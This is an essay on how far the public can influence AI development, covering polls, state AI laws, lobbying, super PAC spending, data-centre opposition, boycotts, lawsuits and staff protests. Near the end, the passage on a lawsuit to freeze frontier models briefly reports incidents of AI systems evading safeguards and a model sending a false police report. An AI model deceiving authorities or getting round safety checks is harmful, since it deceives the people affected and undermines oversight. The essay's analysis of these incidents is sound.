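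In China, a company must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. The government publishes drafts of such rules for public comment, but citizens cannot vote it out of office if it ignores their comments.

### Where the public can get in

Americans elect the president who signed the June order and the Congress that could replace it with a law. But Congress never voted on the framework, and when people vote for a candidate, they use one vote to express their views on AI, taxes, wars and every other issue.

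American agencies must usually publish a draft rule and consider comments from anyone. But the public had no chance to comment on the most drastic decision of June, an export control imposed by a letter to one company. Congress exempted export controls from the comment requirement, which would not have covered the letter anyway because it was not a general rule.

To sue in a federal court, people generally must show that they have suffered or will soon suffer a specific harm themselves. Anthropic's customer could say that it had lost a service it used, but someone who fears that a future model will kill everyone would find it much harder to show such a harm. Trump's order also states that it gives nobody a right they can enforce in court.

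People can refuse to use a product, but Daly (2026), in *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control*, points out that we may choose freely among the options on a screen and still have very little influence over who decides what those options are. The public has no formal say in some decisions. Nobody outside a company votes on what it trains next, or is entitled to comment on how it uses an unreleased model to build its successor.

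### People with no vote

About 96% of the world's people live outside the United States, and most of them also live outside China. Bracy notes in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* that when the Commerce Department acted in June, it cut off foreigners wherever they were, including some of Anthropic's own staff. Suppose a clinic in Nairobi had used Fable 5 to translate patients' records. It would have lost the model overnight, with no member of Congress to complain to. It could not have planned for this either, because as of July the government had not published the framework's procedures, standards or definitions (HSF Kramer, 2026). Conner (2026) also asks in *The Many Open Questions* whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

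A foreign government can regulate what companies sell in its own country. This works best for a market as large as the European Union, because a company can afford to leave a small one. Tech Policy Press expects few foreign businesses to be comfortable relying heavily on models that can disappear overnight. They can instead download a model with open weights, one whose developer has published the numbers that make it work, and run it on their own computers. Nobody in Washington can then switch it off, but its users still had no part in deciding how it was built. Having their own copy also doesn't protect people from what others do with AI, and the families in Minab had no say in how the American military chose its targets.

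### Two claims to test

Some people conclude that the public has almost no influence over AI. If they are right, we would expect companies and governments to carry on much as before when most people object, and to change course only for their own reasons, such as profit or rivalry. Others think the public's influence is real but slow, indirect and mostly local. If so, we would expect to find decisions that changed because people objected, often after months or years, through officials such as attorneys general, and more often over a data centre than over a model. Formal rights cannot settle the question, because a vote may change nothing and people may frighten a company into a concession without one.

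## How far public opinion moves AI policy

One way to test whether the public has any influence over AI is to compare what people tell pollsters with the laws that followed.

### What people want

The AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research group at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 American adults from 24 to 28 September 2026, about two weeks after Coxon resigned from Anthropic. In the poll, 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% said it was developing too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Among Democrats, 76% said too fast, compared with 54% of Republicans. About eight in ten respondents thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. The margin of error was 2.9 percentage points.

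People were worried well before September. In February the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, surveyed 5,119 adults and found that about two-thirds thought AI was advancing too quickly and only 2% too slowly (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). In a June Pew survey summarised by SSRS, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. *Americans' Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026) reports that worry about the speed of AI has grown further, and that young adults account for much of the new concern about education and the environment.

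Many people also object to the companies' ultimate aim of building superintelligence. In a late September poll of 1,000 registered voters by Bryson Gillette, a public affairs firm, 58% opposed companies building it, and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it (Mousicos, 2026, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*).

The parties differ more over how serious the danger is. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious in a poll for The Economist from 18 to 21 September.

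British opinion looks similar. YouGov found that 47% of Britons would support a tax on work done by AI and 20% would oppose it. Voters for Reform UK, a right-wing party, were almost evenly split. *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026) reports that three in five Britons say they are not fans of the big AI companies. In an April survey described in King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026), seven in ten respondents were worried about the economic effects of AI and one in five expected it to cause civil unrest. Yet YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* notes that half the country uses AI every week, so using AI can't be taken as approval of how companies develop it.

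### How much control people feel they have

In a June 2025 Pew survey, 57% of Americans said they had little or no control over whether AI is used in their lives, and 61% wanted more control (Pew Research Center, *AI in Americans’ lives*). When Pew asked about medical care a year later, many people again thought they had no say over whether their doctor used AI and wanted more say (Pew, *Many Americans don’t think they have a say*).

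Some people feel powerless over both a doctor's software and national policy, though the two feelings are different. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who expects self-driving lorries to take his job, said after the AP-NORC poll, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it" (Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026)). The *Diffusion UK AI Compass Report* quotes a former teacher in Lancashire who said AI is "for those people up there, it's not for us."

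In Pew's February survey, 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively. Since 2024, the share who lacked confidence had fallen from 70% to 61% among Republicans and risen from 54% to 74% among Democrats. A Republican had replaced a Democrat in the White House in between, which probably explains much of the change. Some opinions about AI policy therefore follow politics instead of driving it, so agreement between voters' views and their party's actions is weak evidence that the views caused the actions.

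### What research says about opinion and policy

The best-known study of public influence in the United States is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They collected 1,779 questions about proposed policy changes from national surveys conducted between 1981 and 2002, and checked whether the government made each change within four years. For each question, they estimated the views of people in the middle of the income range and of people richer than 90% of the population. They also recorded which side the most powerful interest groups took.

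Gilens and Page found that middle-income people had almost no influence on government policy once the rich and interest groups were taken into account. Middle-income people seem to have influence when considered alone, because the government was more likely to adopt policies they liked. The government made a change about 18% of the time when one in five rich people wanted it, and about 45% of the time when four in five did.

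Critics accept the data but doubt that they can support this conclusion. J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien counted how often the two income groups disagreed. Majorities of both took the same side on 1,594 of the questions:

1,594 ÷ 1,779 ≈ 90%

On these questions, a government that listened only to the rich would make the same choices as one that listened only to the middle class, so only the remaining 185 questions can distinguish the two. The rich got their way on 53% of those (about 98) and the middle class on 47% (about 87). If a fair coin toss had decided each question, a split at least that uneven would have occurred nearly half the time.

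Omar Bashir tested the statistical method on simulated data and found that it tends to greatly underestimate the influence of middle-income people. Peter Enns pointed out that the rich and middle-income people usually rank policies in the same order even when their levels of support differ. Suppose 80% of the rich and 70% of middle-income people support policy A, while 40% of the rich and 30% of middle-income people support policy B. The groups are ten points apart on each policy, but a government that can pass only one will please both groups by choosing A.

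Gilens and Page reply that getting what you want because richer people happen to want it too is coincidence, not influence. They have a point, since people who win only by coincidence will lose as soon as the rich change their minds. Even an equal split of the 185 questions would give the richest tenth a great deal of power for its size. But the cases that would reveal ordinary people's influence are scarce, so we can rarely measure it, and the data do not show that it is absent.

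The same problem is worse for AI, because there have been only a handful of major decisions and the organised interests are divided. Anthropic, for example, supports some rules that other companies oppose. We can still ask whether majorities got what they wanted.

### Two states and three laws

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill to regulate AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to test whether a model could cause a catastrophe, keep the ability to shut it down and hire outside auditors. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, arguing that it focused on the size of a model rather than how people used it.

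Polls disagreed about whether most Californians supported the bill. The AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, found 70% in favour and 13% against. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, found 28% in favour and 46% against, after telling people that small startups might face fines of tens of millions of dollars. Most respondents probably knew little about the bill before the interviewer described it. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) reviewed opinion research, mostly from North America and Europe, and warned that results depend heavily on how pollsters frame the question. They still found general support for regulation, so we can be more confident that people want safety rules than that they wanted this bill.

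Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, a weaker bill that Anthropic had endorsed. It requires safety plans and incident reports and protects employees who raise concerns, but it does not require outside audits or the ability to shut a model down.

New York followed a similar path. In June 2025 its legislature passed the RAISE Act, which Assemblymember Alex Bores and one other legislator sponsored. The original bill would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes that removed the ban, brought the rest close to California's law and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

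### The fight over preemption

Some in the industry have asked Congress for *preemption*, a national law that overrides state laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a large tax and spending bill, 215 to 214. The bill included a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who voted for the bill, said afterwards that she had not known the clause was there.

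A YouGov poll for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative group that opposed the clause, found voters against it by about three to one. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That margin exaggerates how strongly senators opposed the clause. Ted Cruz, its main supporter in the Senate, had tried to save it with a compromise and voted to remove it only when the compromise collapsed. Public opinion was also not the only pressure on senators. State attorneys general from both parties, Republican governors and children's safety groups, who have more direct access to senators than most people who answer polls, had campaigned against the clause.

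Supporters of preemption tried again in the autumn, but Congress left it out of its annual defence bill in December. President Trump then signed an executive order that called for a national law, directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with laws the administration considers too burdensome. A president cannot repeal a state's law by order, so the laws remain in force unless a court or Congress overrides them. Mousicos reports that Congress had still passed no federal law on AI by 30 October 2026. States therefore remain free to act, and California legislators were considering the much stricter SB 27 by December.

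| Decision | What most people seem to have wanted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, 2024 | Safety rules, though polls on the bill conflict | Governor vetoed it |
| SB 53, 2025 | Safety rules | California passed a weaker law |
| RAISE Act, 2025 | Safety rules | New York passed it after weakening it |
| Ten-year ban on enforcing state laws, 2025 | No ban | Senate removed it |
| National safety law | Government action to keep AI under human control | None by 30 October 2026 |

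The majority did best when it wanted Congress to leave things as they were. American government gives opponents many chances to block a proposal, so any change is hard to make. Even when 80% of the public favoured a change in Gilens and Page's data, the government made it only about 43% of the time. This helped the public against preemption, because the industry needed a new law and its opponents only had to block it. It works against the public on safety, because companies can carry on while Congress does nothing.

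These cases are some evidence that public opinion affects policy, since two states passed laws after several large companies had resisted stronger versions. But they don't show how much public opinion mattered. Newsom might have signed SB 53 because voters wanted it, because Anthropic and his expert advisers made it look reasonable, or for both reasons.

### Wanting something and voting on it

In September 2026 an organisation that Bores had just launched commissioned a poll of 1,502 registered voters. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that voters in both parties thought the American public should decide the future of AI, not billionaires in Silicon Valley. Half said AI was moving too fast. But when the pollsters gave them a list of 13 issues, AI came last.

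We should be careful with the first result, because Bores wants the public to have more say and few people would tell a pollster that billionaires should decide. The ranking is more believable because it is awkward for the organisation that paid for it.

*Salience* is how much weight voters give an issue compared with others. A politician who ignores the majority on an issue with low salience may lose very few votes. Suppose a district has 100,000 voters who divide as in the AP-NORC poll, with 64% wanting slower AI and 8% wanting it faster. If one in a hundred on each side would change their vote over AI, a politician who supports limits gains

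64,000 × 0.01 − 8,000 × 0.01 = 560 votes

Now suppose that an industry group would respond with advertisements that lose the politician 1,000 votes. Supporting limits would then lose the politician 440 votes overall. If the same share of people wanted limits but three in a hundred cared enough to switch, the gain would rise to 1,680 votes, and the politician would come out ahead despite the advertisements.

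Low salience also affects policy between elections, because a legislator who has heard from no voters about a technical clause may rely on lobbyists to explain it. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper studied rules on corporate takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. He found that organised managers usually got the rules they wanted while voters paid little attention, and that this advantage shrank when an issue became prominent. Takeover rules are very different from AI safety, but both are complicated and few voters follow the details.

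### What the industry spends

OpenSecrets, a group that tracks political money, counted 648 companies lobbying the federal government on AI in 2024, up from 458 the year before. OpenAI's spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to about $1.8 million in 2024 and about $3 million in 2025. Meta spent about $26 million in 2025, though that covers everything it lobbied on. These figures exclude lobbying in the states, where legislators have passed the main laws on frontier models.

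Election spending is larger. A *super PAC* is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited money on elections, as long as it acts independently of candidates. The largest AI super PAC, Leading the Future, began in August 2025 and said it had raised $125 million by the end of that year. Its main donors were the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna. It wants a single national policy and opposes state regulation it considers excessive. By early 2026, Meta had committed $65 million to its own super PACs for state elections.

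Public First, a network that supports candidates who favour AI safety rules, set out to raise $50 million. Anthropic gave it $20 million in February 2026. Even at $50 million, Public First would have had only about a quarter as much as Leading the Future and Meta's committees:

50 ÷ (125 + 65) ≈ 26%

The side that wanted more regulation therefore also depended heavily on money from a frontier AI company, Anthropic. Anthropic agrees with most voters that AI needs stronger rules, but it can stop funding that side if its view changes.

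Many people dislike this kind of influence. About seven in ten Americans say social media companies have too much political power (St. Aubin, 2026, *Majority of Americans Say Social Media Companies, News Outlets Have Too Much*). In a poll described by Common Dreams, AI industry money looked worse to voters than money from AIPAC, a controversial pro-Israel lobby (2026, *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic*). But voters can hold a donation against a candidate only if they know about it, and super PACs often have names that reveal nothing about their donors.

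### The defeat of Alex Bores

Bores ran for Congress in Manhattan. In November 2025, Leading the Future made him its first target and announced a multimillion-dollar campaign to defeat him. Groups in the Public First network spent money to support him. Nichols (2026), in *How a New York Primary Wound Up at the Center*, called the contest "brutal (and super-expensive)". Bores lost the Democratic primary in June 2026.

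The advertisements against Bores attacked his earlier job at Palantir, the company that makes Maven, and Palantir's work for the immigration authorities. Bores said he had left over that work. Joe Lonsdale, a donor to the super PAC Leading the Future, had helped found Palantir, so he is unlikely to have objected to the company itself. Telling voters that Bores wanted to regulate AI might have helped him, because most of them wanted that too. By talking about immigration, the super PAC could punish him for his AI law without drawing voters' attention to AI.

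We can't tell whether the industry's money defeated Bores. His rivals included a former aide to the retiring congressman and a grandson of President Kennedy, and any of them might have won without the industry's help. The attacks also made Bores nationally known, which probably brought him extra donations and attention. And since voters were choosing between people, not policies, the result doesn't show whether they liked the RAISE Act.

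Other research makes it plausible, but not certain, that the advertisements mattered. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman reviewed 49 field experiments on American campaigns and found that contacting voters had, on average, no effect on whom they chose in general elections. Persuasion sometimes worked in primaries, where voters cannot just pick their usual party. But when Leading the Future backed two former members of Congress in the Illinois primaries of March 2026, Melissa Bean won and Jesse Jackson Jr. lost.

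A super PAC's win count is also a poor measure of its influence. Suppose it backs 20 candidates, 17 of whom would have won anyway, and 18 of them win. Its success rate is 90%, but its money may have changed only one result. A better test would compare many pairs of candidates who were level in early polls, where only one candidate in each pair had the industry's money.

The money may also frighten politicians who never appear in such a comparison. A legislator who sees what happened to Bores might decide not to sponsor a similar bill, and the public would not know there had been anything to vote on. Not everyone has been deterred, since a California senator introduced SB 27 less than six months after the primary. Bores himself saw an opening and told Gioino (2026), in *'Give the American people a say in how AI develops'*, "Even the questions that are being asked are up for grabs."

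### The elections of November 2026

Voters who wanted to slow AI down had no obvious party to choose. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle AI and 21% the Republicans, while 39% said neither could do a good job. Rothschild (2026) reports in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* that a New York Times/Siena poll gave the Republicans a small lead on AI, their only favorable result in that poll. They led even though two-thirds of adults in the AP-NORC poll disapproved of how Trump was dealing with AI.

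The Democrats won decisively. *The Wide-Open Middle* (2026), a survey of 1,518 registered voters by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, attributes their victory mainly to dissatisfaction with how the Republicans had governed. The party that voters trusted more on AI did not do better, and the winners had no clear lead on the issue, which suggests that AI did not decide the election. The new Congress, which meets in January 2027, therefore has no clear mandate on AI, and its members may still be guided by donors or by polls.

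A national result can hide local differences. The Associated Press reported in October that data centres had featured prominently in several major races. Voters who never think about frontier models may care a great deal about a large data centre near their homes, and they know which officials can refuse it permission.

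## What protest, lawsuits and local opposition have achieved

A data centre, a building full of computers that train or run AI models, needs land, a lot of electricity and usually a permit. Residents can argue against one nearby at a public meeting, in front of officials they elect. Nobody holds such a meeting before a company trains a new model, so people who object have to march, sue, cancel a subscription or, if they work for the company, refuse to help. For each kind of pressure, we can ask which decision changed and whether it would have changed anyway.

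### How many data centres people have stopped

Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 American data centre projects, worth about $130 billion, from January to March 2026, according to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026). TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports that the group counted 45 such projects, worth $68 billion, from April to June. They made up more than half of the large projects the group had begun tracking in those months. The group also found 843 local organisations campaigning against data centres, in every state except Hawaii.

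Relae, a climate solutions company, found that community opposition stopped 16 data center projects from July to September 2026, up from seven in the same months of 2025 (Johnson, 2026, *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*). McLaren (2026), in *Data center cancellations double*, puts the investment halted in that quarter at $64 billion. But Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) puts the figure at about $130 billion, and at least $260 billion for the year so far.

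The estimates differ partly because only about 60% of projects have a disclosed cost. All the groups making the estimates also benefit commercially if the problem looks bigger. Data Center Watch belongs to 10a Labs, an AI intelligence company, and charges for its full reports, while Heatmap sells a data service to developers and investors. Heatmap, however, thinks its own total is probably too low.

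We can't tell from these figures how many projects would have gone ahead without the protests. In February the research firm Sightline Climate looked at 140 data centres that developers planned to finish in 2026 and expected 30 to 50% of them to be late. It blamed shortages of power and electrical equipment as well as opposition (Hiar, 2026, *Data center construction delays grow*). Some developers who gave up after a protest may have been about to give up for another reason. Heatmap found that developers cancelled about half of the projects that met local opposition this year, but to know how much the opposition contributed, we would also need the cancellation rate for projects that nobody opposed.

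### Hill County's three-week ban

On 12 May 2026, the commissioners of Hill County, a rural area south of Dallas, banned new data centres for a year. They had just heard hours of hostile testimony from residents. Insurance Journal's *Dallas Exurb Hits Pause on Data Centers in Rare Texas Rebuke* (2026) reports that the commissioners were worried about the water supply and the quality of life. RCM Hill had by then spent more than 16 months and nearly $1 million preparing to build a large data centre in the county, according to its later lawsuit, and several other developers had approached the county that spring.

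RCM Hill sued for $100 million, arguing that Hill County had no legal authority to impose its data center moratorium. On 4 June the commissioners unanimously lifted the moratorium to protect taxpayers from the possible cost, and replaced it with a checklist for developers (Texas Public Radio, *Hill County drops data center moratorium after lawsuit, adopts new review requirements*, 2026). Shane Brassell, who heads the commission, still called the moratorium a success and said the checklist had a firmer legal basis (Goldenstein, *Texas county rescinds its data center moratorium after $100 million lawsuit*, 2026).

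The residents therefore changed the conditions for building data centres but lost the power to refuse them. Their testimony probably led to both the ban and the checklist, since the commissioners acted straight after hearing it. Texas gives its counties very little control over land use, and Hood County, also in North Texas, had already rejected two proposed bans after a state senator warned that they would be illegal. Cities have more power, and in June San Marcos became the first in Texas to pause data centres, according to The Texas Tribune (2026).

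### When states step in

On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre waiting to connect to the Texas grid and said none could move forward until it was complete (Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026)). Hill County had been unable to impose such a pause. The first batch contained 300 projects, about 270 of them data centres. Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott’s Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December* pointed out that no large data centre would come online until after the November elections.

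Grid officials had good technical reasons to check such a long queue, so Abbott might have ordered an audit anyway. The opposition more plausibly explains why he went further and stopped everything three months before he faced the voters. Heatmap's *Was This Really the Data Center Election?* (2026) concludes that data centres probably did not change many votes, but a governor worried about losing votes over them still has a reason to act before an election.

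Abbott lost, and by 18 November Texas regulators were reviewing data centre permits again (Scripps News' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026)). They soon approved a major permit for SpaceX. The next governor, Gina Hinojosa, has promised a new pause when she takes office in January, according to Focal News' *Texas Resumes Data Center Permits After Abbott's Pause* (2026).

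New York's pause has lasted longer. On 14 July Governor Kathy Hochul stopped the state from issuing environmental permits for a year to data centres that can use 50 megawatts or more, while officials write new rules. In May, data centres wanting nearly 12,000 megawatts were waiting to connect to the state's grid, according to the law firm Linklaters (2026). By early December the legislature was sending Hochul a stricter bill (Dalban, 2026, in *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far*). Maine's legislature approved a statewide pause earlier in the year, but the governor vetoed it. In September even Loudoun County in Virginia, which has more data centres than anywhere else in the world, voted to pause new applications.

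### Does this slow AI down or move it elsewhere?

A developer whose site is rejected usually looks for another or finds a way to keep the first. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously refused to annex the site of a huge data centre called Project Blue. Annexation would have given the site city water. The developer kept the site, just outside the city limits, and redesigned the data centre to use far less water for cooling. The protests had reduced the project's water use but had not stopped it, and state regulators approved its electricity supply that December.

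Bracewell (2026), a law firm that advises on energy projects, wrote that Texas developers were "recalibrating, rather than retreating" during Abbott's audit. The firm has a commercial interest in sounding confident about Texas, but the rush back to the permit office in November suggests it was right.

Developers also propose more data centres than they need, because they expect to lose some. Imagine that a company proposes 20 sites in order to build 12. Half of them meet opposition, and the company cancels half of those:

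20 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 5

Suppose a company has 20 possible sites, faces opposition at 10 of them and cancels half of those 10. It still has 15 sites and has lost only some time and money. If opposition spreads to all 20 and the company again cancels half, it has only 10 sites and must build less than it wanted. Opposition can therefore have almost no effect on the total amount built for years, then start to reduce it quite suddenly.

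The United States may be approaching that point. Heatmap estimates that about $1 trillion of planned investment now faces serious local opposition, more than the roughly $800 billion that the largest technology companies expect to spend on data centres and AI this year. The figures are not directly comparable, because companies spend the money for each project over several years. Companies can also build abroad, although Data Center Watch has begun to track similar campaigns in Europe, Australia and South Africa.

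Even a shortage of computing would not necessarily slow the research that worries people like Coxon. A company with too few chips can raise prices or limit customers' use, and keep its chips for training. At present, blocking a site mostly moves AI development elsewhere, though pauses in several large states at once could slow it. New York's pause will provide a test when it ends in July 2027. If most of the projects in the state's queue are under construction in other states by then, the pause will have moved them.

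Most people who oppose data centres want to protect their water, their electricity bills or the view from their windows. They get what they want if the project moves to another county, but the move does nothing for someone who fears superintelligence.

### Signatures and marches

The largest petition about superintelligence asked for a ban that no planning officer has the power to impose. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group, called for development to be prohibited until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely, and strong public support. More than 100,000 people signed, including Geoffrey Hinton, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump.

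No frontier company stopped, and two weeks after the statement Microsoft announced a new superintelligence team, although it promised to build only systems that people could control. The statement did show politicians that people who agree on almost nothing else could agree on a ban, and Bernie Sanders proposed a similar one the following September. But Sanders was responding to Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's estimate, so he might well have proposed it without the statement.

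Marches have been much smaller. On 21 November 2026 about 1,000 people, most of them young, walked from near the BBC's headquarters in London to the prime minister's residence in Downing Street. They wanted a pause on the most advanced systems and international rules (CiudadCCS, *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*). Two weeks later hundreds more followed the same route behind giant heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg (Mills, 2026, *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*). Its organisers also objected to surveillance, the theft of copyrighted work and damage to the environment. Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* calls for more democratic oversight but doesn't ask for a particular law, which makes it hard for ministers to agree to the demand or for anyone to tell whether the march succeeded.

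There is no sign yet that either march changed a decision. A thousand people is a small crowd for London, where the largest demonstrations draw hundreds of thousands. Marches can still help a campaign recruit, and some new members may later take action that a company or minister finds harder to ignore.

### Cancelling ChatGPT

The biggest consumer boycott began at the end of February 2026, when OpenAI announced its contract for classified military work after the government had acted against Anthropic. Sensor Tower, which tracks app use, found that the number of Americans deleting ChatGPT from their phones rose by 295% in one day. The organisers of the QuitGPT campaign claimed that 1.5 million people had taken part, but their count included people who had only signed a pledge or shared a message.

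OpenAI responded within days. Sam Altman admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and the company kept the contract but added wording against using its models for domestic surveillance of Americans.

ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users at the time, so even the campaign's own figure amounts to

1.5 million ÷ 900 million ≈ 0.17%

or one user in 600. That is too few to hurt OpenAI's income much. But Claude, the obvious alternative, went to the top of Apple's list of free apps the same weekend, and a company in a close race has reason to fear that its customers will get used to a rival. Hundreds of staff at OpenAI and Google had also signed a letter supporting Anthropic's limits. We can't separate the effect of the customers from that of the staff. Since Altman had defended the contract when he announced it, he would probably not have rewritten it that week if nobody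 had complained.

### Character.AI and its young users

Character.AI let people talk to chatbots that played a character, such as a friend, a therapist or somebody from a film. In February 2024 Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old boy in Florida, died by suicide after months of intense conversations with one of them. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, its founders and Google, which had close ties to the company. She argued that the chatbot was a defective product and that the company was negligent in offering it to children.

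The company asked the court to dismiss the case, citing the US constitution's protection of free speech. In May 2025 the judge refused, saying she was not prepared at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as speech. The ruling mattered beyond this case because a company that could not rely on free speech might have to defend its design in front of a jury. Other parents also sued, including those of a 13-year-old girl in Colorado.

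In late 2024 Character.AI introduced a separate model for teenagers, clearer warnings that the characters were not real, and a notice after an hour of use. In October 2025 it announced that from 25 November users under 18 could no longer have open-ended conversations with its chatbots. It agreed to settle with the families in January 2026, so no jury decided whether it was liable.

The company faced pressure from government as well as from the lawsuits. By the time of the ban, a federal regulator had opened an inquiry into companion chatbots, California had passed a law about them, and two senators had proposed barring children from using them. But Garcia and other parents had supplied much of the evidence, and she had told her son's story to the Senate a month before the ban. The company also gave up fairly little, since by its own account under-18s made up less than a tenth of its users.

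Character.AI announced its bankruptcy in October 2026, Futurism reported. The company said in December that the buyer of its platform would not receive the accounts or data of users under 18. Other companies still offer similar chatbots, so a teenager who lost access to Character.AI could have switched to another one the same day.

### The attempt to stop frontier AI in court

On 12 November 2026 four non-profit groups asked a court in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models (Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). The groups want to prevent a catastrophe, whereas Garcia went to court over harm that had already happened to one child. The best known of the four is Public Citizen, a consumer group.

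The nonprofits suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. They list five practices that they consider unlawful, including recursive self-improvement and the development of superintelligence, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) describes the attack on Hugging Face and several less familiar incidents, including one in which an AI model sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. It also quotes the companies' executives. Those who have publicly warned that AI might kill everyone will find it awkward to deny the danger in court.

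The groups face at least four obstacles:

- Since 2004 a private group can use this law only if it has itself lost money or property. California's highest court made this easier in 2023 by accepting that an organisation may count staff time it had to spend dealing with the practice it objects to.
- A practice is "unlawful" under this law only if it breaks some other law, and no statute forbids a company to build superintelligence. The groups may have to depend on the word "unfair", which judges interpret in different ways.
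- Californian judges can decline such a case if it would require them to set complicated economic policy, which they think legislators should do.
- The companies can argue that the worst harms are too uncertain to justify stopping an entire industry. Even Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, who sympathises with the suit and finds its evidence on evaded safeguards credible, calls its claims about human extinction speculative.

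A complete freeze therefore seems unlikely. A judge could more easily order something narrower, such as better isolation for tests of hacking ability. California's own suit against OpenAI, filed four days later, avoids the first obstacle because the state doesn't have to show that it lost money.

A day after the case began, no company had filed a response and the case had changed nothing. It might still have an effect even if the groups don't win. If it survives the companies' first attempts to have it dismissed, the groups could demand internal documents about what executives knew, and Congress or newspapers might use whatever became public.

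### Staff who refuse

In 2017 Google began helping the Pentagon with Project Maven, which used AI to recognise objects in drone footage. In 2018 more than 3,000 employees signed a letter asking the company to stop, and about a dozen resigned. That June Google said it would not renew the contract, and it published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. It probably would not have left without the protest, since its managers had hoped for more military work.

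The Pentagon carried on with other suppliers, including Palantir, whose Maven system the military was using when it bombed the school in Minab. Google dropped its promise about weapons in February 2025. Its staff had changed what the company did for several years but did not prevent the military from getting the technology.

Hollywood's writers won more durable limits on AI. About 11,500 went on strike in May 2023, partly over AI. Their union had asked for limits on its use before the strike, but the studios had offered only an annual meeting to discuss new technology. After 148 days, the studios agreed that AI could not receive credit as a writer, that they could not force writers to use it, and that they would tell writers when material they handed over came from AI. This is unusually good evidence that pressure worked, because we know what the studios offered beforehand. The contract did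 not settle whether companies may train AI on the writers' scripts.

AI researchers have much more influence over frontier models than screenwriters do, at least in principle. In 2023 OpenAI's staff reversed the dismissal of Sam Altman in five days by threatening to leave. But nearly all of them took part, and they were supporting their boss. A few employees who challenge management over safety have far less leverage.

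On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported that the company accused them of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with the outside evaluator METR. He said talking to METR was his job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

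Both accounts could be partly true. A company has to protect secrets, and somebody who shares them for a good reason may still break a rule. To judge, we would need to see the rule, the messages and how OpenAI treated people who broke the rule for other reasons, none of which the company has published. The three researchers said in a letter that they feared the way OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals would discourage open disagreement. If they are right, the public will lose some of its best information whatever OpenAI's motive was, because much of what people know about these companies comes from their staff.

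### Why some pressure works

People seem to have most influence when they control something a company needs, such as land, labour, custom or legal permission. The writers could withhold their labour, New York could refuse permits, and ChatGPT's users could take their custom elsewhere, but the marchers in London controlled nothing that an AI company needed.

Controlling something a company needs is not enough if the company can get it elsewhere. Google's engineers could withhold their own work from the Pentagon, but Palantir was willing to replace them. The studios had no other source of experienced screenwriters, because nearly all belonged to the union. Tucson's water was hard to replace, so the developer had to redesign its project. Land is easier to replace, because a plot in one county is much like a plot in the next. Hill County shows that the control must also be legally secure, or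 a developer can sue to remove it.

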